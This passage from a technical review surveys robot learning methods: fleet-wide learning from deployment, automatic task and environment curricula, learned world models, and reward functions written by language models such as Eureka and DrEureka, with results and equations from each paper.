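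People judged whether each attempt had succeeded, corrected some attempts and reset the scenes. A 2026 review, *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation*, describes a vision-language model that labels the attempts and a procedure that discards the failures, but Amin and colleagues' paper contradicts both points.

### Learning While Deploying

RECAP alternates between collecting a batch of attempts and retraining. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) describes a system that does both at once. It used 16 two-armed AgiBot robots to train a single policy for eight tasks. Four involve restocking shelves, freezers and coolers in a grocery store. The other four, which typically take three to five minutes each, are brewing tea, making fruit juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes.

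When an attempt ends, the robot uploads the recording to a shared buffer. A central learner trains on roughly half new recordings and half old ones. Every 50 training steps, it sends the latest policy to the whole fleet, and each robot loads it before its next attempt. In an eight-hour run, recordings took a median of 41 seconds to become available for training, and new policies took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot.

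The learner has to work out which movements led to success when the only reward comes at the end of an attempt that may last thousands of steps. One network, the critic $Q(s,a)$, scores a one-second movement $a$ in a situation $s$. The score is roughly the chance of eventual success, reduced the longer success would take. A second network, the value model $V(s)$, predicts the whole spread of scores that the critic gives to movements recorded in that situation. Training moves the critic's score towards

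$$y=r+\gamma^{30}\,\mathrm{Quantile}_\tau\big(V(s_{t+30})\big)$$

Here $r$ is the reward during the movement, which is zero unless the attempt succeeds in that second, and $\gamma=0.9999$ is the discount for each of the 30 steps. Repeated training passes the reward for final success back to earlier movements, so the useful ones also get high scores.

The quantile matters because a fleet's recordings are so mixed. Suppose that eight of ten recorded movements in some situation score 0.2 and the other two score 0.9. The average is 0.34, which hides the good option, while the 0.9 quantile is 0.9. But looking only at high scores can make the critic's estimates too high, so the system lowers $\tau$ when the predicted scores are widely spread. On the long tasks, the version that predicts the full spread scored 0.91, compared with 0.78 for a value model that predicts a single number.

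The policy update then makes high-scoring movements more likely. The critic can indicate how to change a finished movement to raise its score. Working that signal back through every step in which the VLA refines noise into a movement is expensive and unstable, so the researchers convert it into a separate small correction for each step. In effect, they aim for the policy

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto \pi_\beta(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)$$

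where $\pi_\beta$ is a fixed policy that imitates the demonstrations and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the scores count. A movement that $\pi_\beta$ would almost never make stays unlikely even if the critic overrates it. During deployment, the updates change only the part of the VLA that produces movements, and the part that processes images and language stays frozen.

Wang and colleagues compared the result with a policy trained only on demonstrations, with their own eight-task version of RECAP, and with HG-DAgger, a method that learns from human interventions.

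| Method | Grocery tasks | Long tasks | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| RECAP, adapted | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, before deployment | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Learning While Deploying, after deployment | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The paper's average success rate of 95% comes from the final row, but only the grocery scores measure complete successes. On the long tasks, human evaluators gave each stage a full point, half a point for a small flaw or a single retry, or no points, so a score of 0.91 doesn't mean the robot finished 91% of its cocktails.

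The deployment phase lasted four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings. The system had already trained on 652.5 hours of older data, including 336.6 hours of demonstrations and 187.9 hours in which people explored ways for the task to fail. The older data account for 12 of the 19 percentage points gained over the demonstration-only policy. Operators also intervened during deployment when they thought a robot needed correcting.

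### Collective Experience Learning

Yu, Yu and colleagues (October 2026) removed human corrections from the deployment phase in *Learning from Fleet Experience*. They tested their approach, Collective Experience Learning, with up to 96 AgiBot robots. People first gave demonstrations and corrections to produce a reasonable starting policy for each task. After that, the policy learned to copy only movements that robots made without human help.

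Mirchandani and colleagues found that copying a robot's own successes usually adds little. Yu and colleagues therefore use failures to pick out the most useful successes. In one example, a robot packing a phone keeps adjusting the angle of the box lid until the lid topples over, and an operator marks the attempt as a failure. The software takes a clip of up to three seconds, ending a third of a second before the recording does in case the last frames show only the aftermath. It then searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar-looking stretches.

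To compare recordings, the software turns each frame into a list of numbers, $z$, that describes the camera images and the robot's joint positions. For each successful attempt, it finds the stretch that best matches the $M$ frames of the failure:

$$c=\min_{p}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big\lVert z_i^{\text{fail}}-z_{p_i}^{\text{success}}\big\rVert,\qquad p_i-p_{i-1}\in\{1,2\}$$

The condition on $p$ keeps the frames in order but lets the match advance through the successful recording by one or two frames at a time, because two robots rarely move at the same speed. The software keeps the ten closest matches and adds a second of recording before and after each one, to show how the robot got into position and what it did next.

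Training then draws on these stretches more often. Each short sequence of actions has a weight $w$, and its chance of selection is proportional to that weight. After each search, the weight becomes

$$w\leftarrow 0.88\,w+\text{(fraction of the sequence inside a retrieved stretch)}$$

A new sequence starts with a weight of 0.5. If it lies wholly inside a retrieved stretch, its weight rises to 1.44, which makes it nearly three times as likely as a new sequence to be chosen. If later failures don't match it, its weight shrinks again. When the robots keep toppling the lid, the policy trains more on attempts in which the lid went on, but it is never trained to copy the failed actions.

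The selection mattered in an experiment with 16 robots packaging phones. The starting policy succeeded in 79.2% of trials. Training with the failure-guided search raised this to 86.7%, whereas training equally on all the robots' successes lowered it to 64.2%. Without the extra second on either side of each match, the success rate was even lower, at 57.5%.

The main tests used 120 trials per task, split between two robots that had supplied no training data. After training with the largest fleet for each task, success rates ranged from 93.3% to 99.2%. Success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% in phone packaging with 96 robots, and from 60.0% to 97.5% in phone charging, in which the robot pushes a plug into a power strip, with 16 robots. Flower arranging had little room to improve because it started at 98.3%.

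These figures beat the average for six people steering the robots remotely, which was 75.0% on phone packaging. But individual operators ranged from 25% to 95%, so the policy's lead over the best of them was small. The method also scored 11.5 percentage points higher on average than the researchers' version of RECAP, but that comparison is uneven because, for phone packaging, RECAP had 458 newly collected attempts and one round of training, while the 96 robots made 9,834 attempts in a single day.

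Faults are frequent in a fleet this large. During that day's run, 22 of the 96 robots had 30 faults between them, and a fault or cluster of faults occurred every 22 minutes on average. Most began with computing or network trouble, and nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors. The fleet lost only 1.3% of its operating time because each affected robot could restart while the others carried on. The researchers estimate that if every policy update had waited for one attempt from every robot, the fleet would have completed only a third as many attempts.

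Restarting a robot can be hazardous because a command the server computed before the fault may arrive after the restart, when the arm is in a different position. The software therefore tags each command and discards any meant for the robot's earlier session.

### Whether more robots make a flywheel

Wang and colleagues describe deployment as a "data flywheel" in which robots' experience improves the shared policy, and robots running the better policy then collect broader and more informative experience. Physical Intelligence is more cautious, suggesting that robots' own experience could become the largest source of training data as more of them enter use. Wang Xingxing's snowball analogy is based on the same idea.

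Part of the argument now has good support. Yu and colleagues gave every robot the same collection time and varied the number of robots. On phone packaging, success rose from 50.8% with four robots to 70.8% with eight, 86.7% with 16, 92.5% with 32, 95.0% with 64 and 98.3% with 96. Larger fleets gathered both more data and more varied data, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It does show that a fleet can be too small, since the runs with four and eight robots ended below the starting policy's 79.2%. Those runs may have had too few successes to match the variety of failures.

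There is weaker evidence that each round of data collection and training makes the next one more productive. Each fleet size was a separate run from the same starting policy, so the results show that more data helps, but not that a better policy gathers more useful data. There is some reason to expect later rounds to be less productive on a fixed task. A policy that succeeds 98.3% of the time fails fewer than twice in 100 attempts, which leaves Yu and colleagues' method with fewer and fewer failures to use in its search. Later rounds can stay productive if the robots move on to harder tasks or unfamiliar places, but people choose the tasks in all three systems.

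### The people in the loop

| System | What the robots supply | What people supply |
|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Successful and failed attempts | Demonstrations, corrections, a verdict on each attempt, resets |
| Learning While Deploying | Successful and failed attempts, uploaded as the fleet works | Demonstrations, deliberate exploration of failures, corrections during deployment |
| Collective Experience Learning | Successful attempts to copy, failed ones to search with | Demonstrations and corrections beforehand, then a verdict and a reset for every attempt |

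Collective Experience Learning reduces the need for skilled operators, who are harder to add quickly than robots. But the remaining human work grows with the fleet. The 96 robots together finished 24 attempts a minute, and someone had to judge each one and put the phone, charger, manual and box back in place. Operators also watched for safety and repaired hardware. All 96 robots sat idle while the operators had lunch from noon to one.

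The earlier human teaching also accounts for most of the measured improvement. Across the five tasks, average success was 36.3% after demonstrations and 81.0% after people had corrected the robots. The robots' own experience then raised it to 97.3%. These gains aren't directly comparable, because the last few failures are often the hardest to remove, but the fleet was refining skills that people had already taught it. An automatic success detector and a reset policy could take over some of the remaining work, but they would also bring the difficulties that Mirchandani and colleagues had with a sock and an oven mitt to the whole fleet.

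### Where the "self" is

An individual robot in these fleets does not improve itself. In Learning While Deploying, the critic and the value model stay on the central learner, and the robots receive only the finished policy. In Collective Experience Learning, even the policy runs on six cloud servers, which receive camera images from the robots and send back movement commands. The two test robots performed well without contributing any training data. If anything here improves itself, it is the combination of servers, shared model and fleet, with operators judging the results.

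In these systems, the learner, $x$, improves while the rules in $\varphi$ for improving it stay fixed. RECAP retrains its value function, Learning While Deploying adjusts $\tau$, and Collective Experience Learning changes which recordings it trains on most, but all of these changes follow formulas that the researchers wrote. Yu and colleagues compared sending out a new policy every 100, 500 or 1,500 training steps, and success rates were 75.0%, 86.7% and 80.0%, respectively. The researchers themselves revised $\varphi$ when they chose 500 based on these results.

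Robots that share one policy also share its faults, whereas a bad lesson learned by a robot training on its own would affect only that robot. In Learning While Deploying, 99% of policy deliveries arrived within 55 seconds, so a bad update could reach nearly the whole fleet in about a minute. The published procedure sends out each version on a schedule without first requiring it to pass a test. Keeping the policy close to a fixed reference limits how much one update can change it, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not explicitly model safety.

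Further training can make a shared policy much worse. In preparatory experiments by Yu and colleagues, a policy trained on demonstrations succeeded in 63.3% of stool-assembly trials on the two test robots. After further training on corrections collected with just one robot, it succeeded in 1.7%. The researchers suspect that the policy had adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. They found the problem by testing on other robots. A fleet that loaded the policy without such a test would have lost the skill on every robot at once.

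## Systems that generate their own training tasks and environments

People chose the tasks for all three fleets. The choice matters because a task the robot has mastered teaches it little, while one far beyond its ability produces almost no successes to learn from. In an automatic curriculum, software chooses tasks meant to fall between these extremes. Han and colleagues describe several earlier versions. Teacher-student learning picks tasks according to how fast the learner is improving at them. A reverse curriculum starts the robot close to the goal and gradually moves the starting point back. PAIRED and ACCEL search for environments with high regret, meaning a large gap between the learner's score and the best score known to be possible.

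### Choosing the next task from the scene

Most of that work took place in simulation. *Find Something You Can't Do*, from September 2026, applies the idea to physical objects on a table with a system called FIND. The paper argues that a robot that could reset the objects after any failure would already have much of the skill it is supposed to learn. FIND therefore leaves the objects where they ended up and looks for a task that can start from there.

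The robot is a single arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. Its eight tasks form four pairs that undo each other, such as opening and closing the drawer. Before each attempt, a vision-language model looks at the table and identifies the feasible tasks, using a task list and feasibility rules that people wrote in advance. The software then gives each task $i$ a weight based on $\hat p_i$, its success rate over the last 20 attempts, and draws one from the feasible set $F$:

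$$w_i=\max(\epsilon,\,1-\hat p_i),\qquad P(i)=\frac{w_i}{\sum_{j\in F}w_j}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps a mastered task from disappearing altogether, so the system can notice if the robot gets worse at it.

Leaving the stacking tasks aside, suppose a cube and the mug are on the table and the drawer is closed. The robot has recently succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts at putting the cube in the bowl, 12 of 20 at opening the drawer and 5 of 20 at hanging the mug. The weights are therefore 0.10, 0.40 and 0.75. Dividing each weight by their sum, 1.25, gives probabilities of 8%, 32% and 60%. Taking the mug off the tree has a probability of zero, however low the robot's success rate, because the mug isn't on the tree.

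If the robot now hangs the mug successfully, that task is no longer available, and taking the mug off becomes possible. If the robot succeeds at taking it off 80% of the time, that task gets a weight of 0.20. The drawer is now the most likely choice, with 0.40 of the total weight of 0.70, or 57%. The rule does not plan ahead, so the robot can return to hanging the mug, its weakest task, only after it happens to draw the task of taking the mug off.

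The vision-language model scores each attempt by comparing pictures taken before and after it. The score serves as the training reward and is added to the task's history. In a check against human labels, the model used, GPT-5.6 Terra, judged all 100 pairs of pictures correctly and picked a feasible task in 96 of 100 scenes.

As in RL Token, the VLA stays frozen while a small policy learns to correct its movements. The researchers had first fine-tuned this VLA, π0.5, on 50 demonstrations of each task. A critic $\bar Q$, which averages ten estimates of how good a movement is, decides whether the robot uses the correction $\Delta a$:

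$$a=\begin{cases}a_{\text{VLA}}+\alpha\,\Delta a & \text{if } \bar Q(a_{\text{VLA}}+\alpha\,\Delta a)-\bar Q(a_{\text{VLA}})>\delta\\ a_{\text{VLA}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\alpha$ limits the size of the correction, and $\delta$ is the minimum predicted advantage required to apply it. The corrections start at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the VLA.

Across five runs, average success on the eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%, according to people who judged separate test attempts. The vision-language model's own running score ended at 70.4%. Versions without the weighting rule or without the critic's check improved much less.

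In one six-hour run the robot made 456 attempts, and people had to restore the scene 30 times. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it had left objects in arrangements that were hard to separate, and in two an object was out of reach. The paper attributes most of these cases to positions that the training data barely covered, so the situations where the robot needed help were largely the ones where it most needed practice. The design also depends on tasks that undo each other, and some tasks, such as slicing bread, can't be undone.

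FIND uses a fixed formula to select the tasks it practices, even as those tasks change. Han and colleagues separate three things that can change in a curriculum: the tasks selected, the information the selector stores, and the rule for selecting. FIND changes the first two. A system can produce new and harder tasks indefinitely in this way without changing its generator. If it revised the generator, kept the revision and used it to produce later practice, it would be changing how it learns.

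### POET's paired courses and walkers

FIND chooses from a list of eight tasks. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) had an algorithm invent the tasks as well. POET works in a two-dimensional simulation of a two-legged walker. It starts with one course of level ground and keeps up to 20 obstacle courses at a time, each paired with its own neural-network controller.

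POET makes new courses by randomly changing old ones. A few numbers set each course's stump height, gap width, step height, number of steps and ground roughness, and a random seed fixes the layout. POET can use a course to make new ones once the course's controller scores at least 200 on it (230 counts as solving it). It keeps a new course only if a first test on it gives a score between 50 and 300, which rules out courses that are too hard or too easy, and it favours those least like its earlier ones.

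Each controller trains on its own course, and POET regularly tries it on the others. If it beats the controller training on another course, it replaces that controller there. In one run, a walker on level ground had settled into a crouching shuffle. A copy moved to a new course with small stumps, tripped over them, and eventually learned to stand up and step over them. POET then moved this upright walker back to the level course, where it reached a score of 349, compared with 309 for the crouching walker after the same amount of further training.

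About half of the nearly 19,000 attempted replacements in each run succeeded. Without transfer, POET solved none of the courses in its hardest category. Training directly on a hard course also failed. The best scores on three such courses were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6, because the walkers learned to stop in front of an obstacle to avoid the penalty for falling. A curriculum that gradually raised the difficulty towards a chosen hard course, with the same computing budget, usually fell short too. The useful practice was often on courses that did not look like steps towards the hard one.

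POET's rules for changing courses, admitting them and exchanging agents between them stay fixed, so new courses are output rather than changes to how POET works. The variety of courses is also limited, because randomly changing the numbers that describe a course can widen a gap but cannot add a door. *Enhanced POET* (2020), its direct successor, acknowledges that the original still had difficulty balancing creativity with optimisation.

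### Courses written as code

A language model can write an obstacle course as a program, which allows many more kinds of obstacle. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Environment Curriculum Generation via Large Language Models*, used GPT-4o this way to teach parkour to a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot. In their system, Eurekaverse, GPT-4o writes Python code that sets the height of the ground at every point and places a series of goals along the route.

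Eight copies of the policy train in parallel, each on its own set of courses. The software tests all eight on every course written so far and usually continues from the best. GPT-4o then receives the courses that trained this policy, along with figures such as its success rate, and writes variations of those courses. Five rounds took about a day on eight graphics processors and cost about $15 in language model fees.

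On 20 simulated test courses that GPT-4o had not seen, the final policy reached nearly two more goals on average than one trained on courses designed by people. The policy trained on the human-designed courses learned faster at first, but its progress then levelled off. Feedback on the policy's performance was essential. When the researchers asked for harder courses each round without this feedback, the policy improved at first and then got worse, because the courses no longer matched what it could do. Training only on the final round's courses also worked poorly, because they suited a policy that already had the earlier skills.

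*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to propose a task in words and then write the simulated world, the reward function and a check for success. An archive stores solved and failed tasks, and the models draw on a few related ones for each new proposal. A model then judges whether the new task is interestingly different from the most similar tasks in the archive. If it is, a simulated R2D2 robot with six possible actions trains on it, starting from the policy for the most similar solved task.

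In one run, the robots learned 16 tasks and failed to learn six, and the system discarded one as uninteresting. After they had learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the system proposed a bridge with both. After a robot failed to push a box across a moving platform, the system left pushing out of later platform tasks. In a longer run of 200 rounds, the system invented much more varied tasks, but the researchers skipped the training and assumed that every task could be learned, so that run doesn't show whether robots could learn them.

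The success check is a weak point. When 50 people judged the robots' attempts, they agreed with the generated code 72.7% of the time. A wrong verdict also harms later tasks, because the system builds them on tasks archived as solved. Faldor and colleagues used code because the vision-language models of 2024 were not accurate enough to judge success from images. FIND's results suggest that such models now are, at least for simple tabletop tasks.

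Both systems again produce new output from an unchanged language model. Eurekaverse feeds the policy's results back to GPT-4o, but the model's weights, its instructions and the rule for picking the best policy stay fixed. Liang and colleagues leave fine-tuning the model to future work. In OMNI-EPIC, the archive changes the language model's input. The system can also rewrite the reward or simplify the environment after a failure, but that repair applies only to the current task, and the same generator proposes the next one.

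### The gap between simulation and reality

OMNI-EPIC ran only in simulation, whereas Liang and colleagues also ran their policy on a real Go1. The robot jumped gaps of up to 75 cm and climbed boxes over 50 cm high and a whole staircase. The policy trained on human-designed courses did worse, often triggered the motors' protection and damaged the robot on a ramp, so the researchers stopped those trials. Both policies had the same simulator, reward and training method, so the choice of courses alone made a large difference on hardware.

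A policy can succeed in simulation and fail on a real robot because a simulator simplifies friction, contact, motors and cameras. A common remedy, used in RMA, is to train across a wide range of simulated conditions. Liang and colleagues dealt with vision separately. They first trained a policy that received exact terrain heights from the simulator, then trained a second policy to copy it using only depth-camera images with added noise and random blackouts. On the real staircase, the robot coped with chairs and railings beside the stairs, although the simulation had contained nothing like them.

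These measures prepare the policy for errors in the simulator without correcting them. The feedback GPT-4o received came entirely from simulated training, so Eurekaverse could not detect when a course trained the policy to do something the real robot couldn't do.

Newer systems that Han and colleagues review use evidence from real robots to decide what to simulate. For F4R, people first capture the workspace with a smartphone and align the simulation with it. The system then diagnoses a deployed robot's failures, rebuilds those scenes in simulation, trains the policy further and redeploys it to find new failures. TwinRL uses a digital copy of the scene to choose informative setups for real practice, with human help. SimWorld Studio makes writing and repairing simulated environments part of the learning system. Han and colleagues leave open whether such systems only apply their original selection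 rule to new failures or also revise the rule.

### Practice inside a learned world model

Another way to narrow the gap is to learn the simulator, or world model, from recordings of the real robot. *RISE* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a VLA inside such a model for three two-armed tasks: sorting bricks from a moving conveyor belt, packing a backpack and closing a box.

The world model has two parts. One predicts what the robot's three cameras will see if it carries out a proposed sequence of $H=50$ actions, which takes less than two seconds. The other, $V$, estimates how far along the task is in any frame, real or imagined. The advantage of the sequence is the average progress over the imagined frames $\hat o$, minus the progress in the current frame $o_t$:

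$$A=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H}V(\hat o_{t+k})-V(o_t)$$

If the current frame scores 0.50 and the imagined frames average 0.56, the advantage is +0.06. When the imagined arm carries a blue brick towards the yellow bin, the estimate falls and the advantage can turn negative. The policy then trains on the sequence labelled with its advantage, much as in RECAP.

| Task | Demonstrations only | RECAP, adapted | RISE |
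|---|---|---|---|
| Brick sorting | 35% | 50% | 85% |
| Backpack packing | 30% | 40% | 85% |
| Box closing | 35% | 60% | 95% |

These are success rates on the real robot over 20 trials each. The middle column is the fairer comparison because that policy had the same recordings and essentially the same training as RISE had before its imagined practice. Compared with that policy, imagined practice added 35 to 45 percentage points without any further physical attempts. But RISE relied on extensive recordings, including 3,063 human demonstrations and 610 robot attempts for brick sorting alone. Its world model also took about ten days to train on up to 16 high-end processors.

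Small errors in a predicted video grow when the model keeps predicting from its own output. Yang and colleagues therefore allowed at most two imagined sequences in a row before returning to a real frame. They also had to keep some real data in the training set. In a brick-sorting test, the policy succeeded 50% of the time when 60% of the training data was real, but 5% of the time when 10% was real. They attribute the low success rate at 10% to forgetting. With 90% real data, the policy succeeded 30% of the time, probably because it had too little opportunity to discover anything better.

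RISE keeps both parts of its world model frozen while the policy practises on new experience the model generates. If the model is wrong about some kind of contact, it stays wrong throughout the practice.

### Correcting the model with real attempts

Errors of that kind are dangerous because training pushes the policy towards any action the model rates highly, including actions that would actually fail. If the model wrongly predicts that a loose grip will hold, training rewards loose grips. Han and colleagues add that an improving policy also reaches new situations, where the model is likely to be least reliable. Sharper video does not solve this, since a convincing video of a successful grasp can still be a false prediction.

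*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of this problem by replaying the actions from 50 recorded robot interactions with objects, 20 of which had failed, inside the model. After training on expert demonstrations, which contain few failures, the model predicted success for 11 of the 20 failures. A policy trained on these false successes would learn to copy mistakes. After further training on the robot's own attempts, including failures, the model wrongly predicted success for only one of the 20. It correctly predicted 26 of the 30 real successes, down from 28.

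VLAW repeats this correction in a loop. The robot makes 50 real attempts at each of five kinds of task: stacking blocks, opening a book, wiping a whiteboard, scooping snacks and drawing a circle. People reset the robot and mark each attempt as a success or failure. The researchers retrain the world model on these recordings, together with a large older dataset so that it doesn't become too narrow. The policy then makes 500 imagined attempts per task inside the corrected model and trains on both the real and imagined successes. The cycle runs twice.

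A vision-language model judges the imagined attempts, and it can also mistake failures for successes. When asked for a plain yes or no, it passed 8 of 18 failed attempts in one check. The researchers fine-tuned it on the human verdicts and accepted an attempt only if the model gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, which let far fewer failures through.

Average success on the real robot rose from 46.0% to 74.4% after the first round and 86.8% after the second. Training on only the real successes, with the same number of real attempts, gave 64.8% and then 75.2%. Imagined attempts helped most with drawing a circle, where the final success rate was 78% with them and 56% without. The policy could use the model to find a complete circle starting from scenes in which the real robot had failed to draw one.

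The correction covers only what the cameras record. Han and colleagues note that a world model and a judge that rely on the same visual cues can make the same mistake, such as accepting a part that looks aligned but isn't fully inserted. A force or touch sensor might fix that problem, but more imagined attempts won't.

VLAW comes closest to a revised generator, because it keeps a changed version of its world model and uses it to produce practice in the second round. In the two equations, this means part of $\varphi$ has new weights. The researchers still chose the recipe that produced those weights, including when to collect real attempts, how many to imagine and how strictly to judge them. Testing whether the revised model also improves later learning would require running the second round twice from the same policy, once with each version of the model. Guo and colleagues compared training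 with and without imagined attempts, so that question remains open.

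## Reward functions written by language models

In Eureka, a language model wrote and rewrote the reward, while the task and the simulated world stayed the same. Its successor, Eurekaverse, kept the reward fixed and used GPT-4o to write the obstacle courses.

Writing a reward by hand is tedious. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners said they designed rewards by trial and error, and 89% said the resulting rewards were suboptimal. Rewarding only a finished task is simple, but a robot that starts out moving at random may almost never finish. Engineers therefore also reward steps towards the goal, such as moving a gripper towards a handle, and then have to decide how much each step should count.

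Eureka treats this as a search. Let $\mathcal A(R)$ be the policy that training produces under reward $R$, and let $F$ be the score by which people judge the finished policy. The search looks for

$$R^*=\arg\max_R F\big(\mathcal A(R)\big)$$

$F$ can be as simple as whether a drawer ends up open.

### Eureka's loop

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what can be measured, such as joint angles and object positions. It writes 16 reward functions as short Python programs. Some contain bugs, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran. The software trains a separate policy in simulation with each working program and scores the policies with $F$. GPT-4 then receives the best reward function with its training statistics and writes 16 revisions. Each search lasts five rounds, and the researchers ran five searches per task,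 for up to 400 training runs per task.

The statistics show how $F$ and each term of the reward changed during training. Fixed instructions direct GPT-4 to rescale, rewrite or remove a term that barely changes, shrink a term much larger than the others, and replace the whole reward if success stays near zero. When the researchers supplied only the values of $F$, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

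Here is an invented example. An arm has to pull a drawer open by 39 cm, and the first reward is

```
reach  = exp(-10 * distance(gripper, handle))
pull   = drawer_opening            # in metres
reward = reach + pull
```

After training, `reach` has climbed to 0.95, `pull` is stuck near 0.01, and 3% of attempts succeed. The arm has learned to hold its gripper at the handle. That already earns 0.95 at every step, and pulling the drawer out by a centimetre adds only 0.01. A revision might be

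```
reach  = exp(-10 * distance(gripper, handle))
pull   = drawer_opening / 0.39     # 1.0 when fully open
reward = 0.2 * reach + 2.0 * pull
```

Waiting at the handle now earns 0.19, and each centimetre of pulling adds about 0.05. If the policy trained on this version of the reward function gets the best $F$ in its round, the next round starts from this version.

GPT-4's real revisions look similar. In one, a simulated hand had to turn an object to a target orientation, and the first reward scored only the orientation. When this reward levelled off, GPT-4 responded by adding a penalty for spinning the object too fast. The hand's score, which counts consecutive successes, rose from 9.29 to 10.43.

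### Twenty-nine tasks and a spinning pen

Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot. Twenty of the tasks use a pair of robot hands, for example to open scissors or pour from a kettle. On 24 of the 29 tasks (83%), Eureka's rewards matched or beat those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. The average improvement was 52%, on a scale that compares each reward with the human one and caps very large gains.

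The comparison isn't perfectly even. The training settings favored the human rewards, for which they had been tuned, but Eureka selected its rewards after hundreds of tries, using the same score that decided the comparison. The gap was still sometimes large. On the kettle task, the human reward produced 11% success, and one round of revision starting from that reward produced 91%. The researchers suspect that people know which quantities matter but are less good at combining them.

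The best-known result is a simulated five-fingered hand that repeatedly spins a pen through a set sequence of poses. A policy trained from scratch on this task with Eureka's reward could not complete one cycle. The researchers therefore first trained the policy to turn the pen to random poses, then continued training it on the spinning sequence with the same reward. They devised this curriculum themselves, and they tested the pen spinning only in simulation.

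### DrEureka and the real robot

In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to a physical robot, the Unitree Go1. They asked the language model for a reward function that would make the robot move forward at 2 metres per second. In a safety instruction, they explained that the policy would run on a real robot and should keep the torso level at a height of about 34 cm and move the legs smoothly within the joints' limits.

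Without the safety instruction, the search settled on

$$R=e^{-(v-2)^2/2}-0.25\,\lVert a_t-a_{t-1}\rVert-0.25\,\lVert\omega\rVert$$

where $v$ is forward speed, $a_t$ is the current command to the joints and $\omega$ is how fast the body is rotating. In simulation this policy ran at 1.83 metres per second, a little faster than the 1.70 of the policy trained with the safety instruction. It did so with three feet and its hip dragging along the ground. The real robot fell on its face at the starting line, while the policy trained with the instruction walked at 1.21 metres per second.

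The reward written under the safety instruction multiplies its terms instead of adding them:

$$R=r_{\text{speed}}\cdot r_{\text{height}}\cdot r_{\text{level}}\cdot r_{\text{limits}}\cdot r_{\text{smooth}}$$

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so speed can't make up for bad posture. The height term is $e^{-5|h-0.34|}$, where $h$ is the height of the torso in metres. A torso 10 cm too low cuts the whole reward to 61% of what it would otherwise be.

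DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose how much to vary the simulator's physics during training, the kind of variation that RMA relies on. The software first runs the policy in simulations that change one property at a time, such as friction, and records the range over which the policy still works. GPT-4 then chooses which properties to vary and by how much, within those limits. For instance, it kept changes in gravity small, with the comment that they could represent slight slopes. Without this preliminary test, 15 of 16 policies moved in a jerky and dangerous way on the real robot, and many tripped the motors' protection.

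With both parts in place, the 16 policies averaged 1.66 metres per second on a real five-metre track, compared with 1.32 for a policy trained with a reward and settings designed by people. That policy was trained for a range of speeds rather than one, so the 16 policies may have been faster partly because they were more specialised.

The researchers then had the robot balance on a yoga ball, a task for which no reward or settings existed. The simulator could model only a rigid ball, and the researchers warned GPT-4 about this in the prompt. In one recorded revision, GPT-4 doubled the reward for staying high, made it grow smoothly with height, and increased the penalty for jerky movement fivefold. The average task score during training rose from 116 to 408. In the laboratory, the real robot stayed on the ball for 15.4 seconds on average, with a person holding a horizontal leash to keep it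 within a safe area. Outdoors, with its speed limited, it stayed on for over four minutes, across grass and pavements and while someone kicked the ball.

In DrEureka, GPT-4 received no results from the hardware, so a fall on the real track could not change the next reward function. The researchers tried all 16 walking policies on the robot because the system could not predict which would work best.

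### The search since Eureka

Most later systems keep Eureka's loop but change how it searches. REvolve keeps a population of rewards rather than a single best one. RF-Agent explores a tree of revisions. CARD saves training time by rejecting any reward that fails to rank earlier successful attempts above failed ones. Text2Reward takes comments from people, and according to *Weights or Skills?* (2026), it matched or beat expert-written rewards on most of 17 tasks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reimplements 14 methods in one framework so they can be compared fairly.

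Six of the methods performed similarly when given equal training budgets, though REvolve did somewhat better. Only four of 30 individual design choices clearly helped, and these were simple, such as giving the language model a summary of the feedback or a history of four rounds. Eureka, by contrast, keeps only the latest reward and its statistics. Later rounds of revision helped less and less. The paper's explanation is that most of these rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights, as the drawer revision did.

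The loop also takes a lot of compute, because every candidate reward needs a full training run. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) avoids this by having a model revise its code after a single trial. This is much faster, but by the paper's own account, Eureka's approach reaches higher performance where large-scale training helps. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) uses a small version of Eureka's loop, with GPT-6 Astra, as a baseline. In that version, the agent first builds the simulated task and the evaluator, both of which people supplied for the original.

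*RDA* (2026) changes the feedback given to the language model. Eureka's statistics can show that a reward term stopped rising, but not what the robot was doing at the time. In RDA, a vision-language model looks at the robot's attempts, diagnoses what went wrong and judges which parts of the task are complete. The search never uses $F$, so RDA can work on tasks for which nobody has written $F$.

### General reward models

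A more radical alternative is to replace the reward code written for each task with a general reward model, which takes an instruction and images of an attempt, and scores the attempt at whatever task the instruction describes. Ghasemipour and colleagues' step-counting scorer is one example. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, count 114 methods for judging robot behaviour with the help of large pretrained models.

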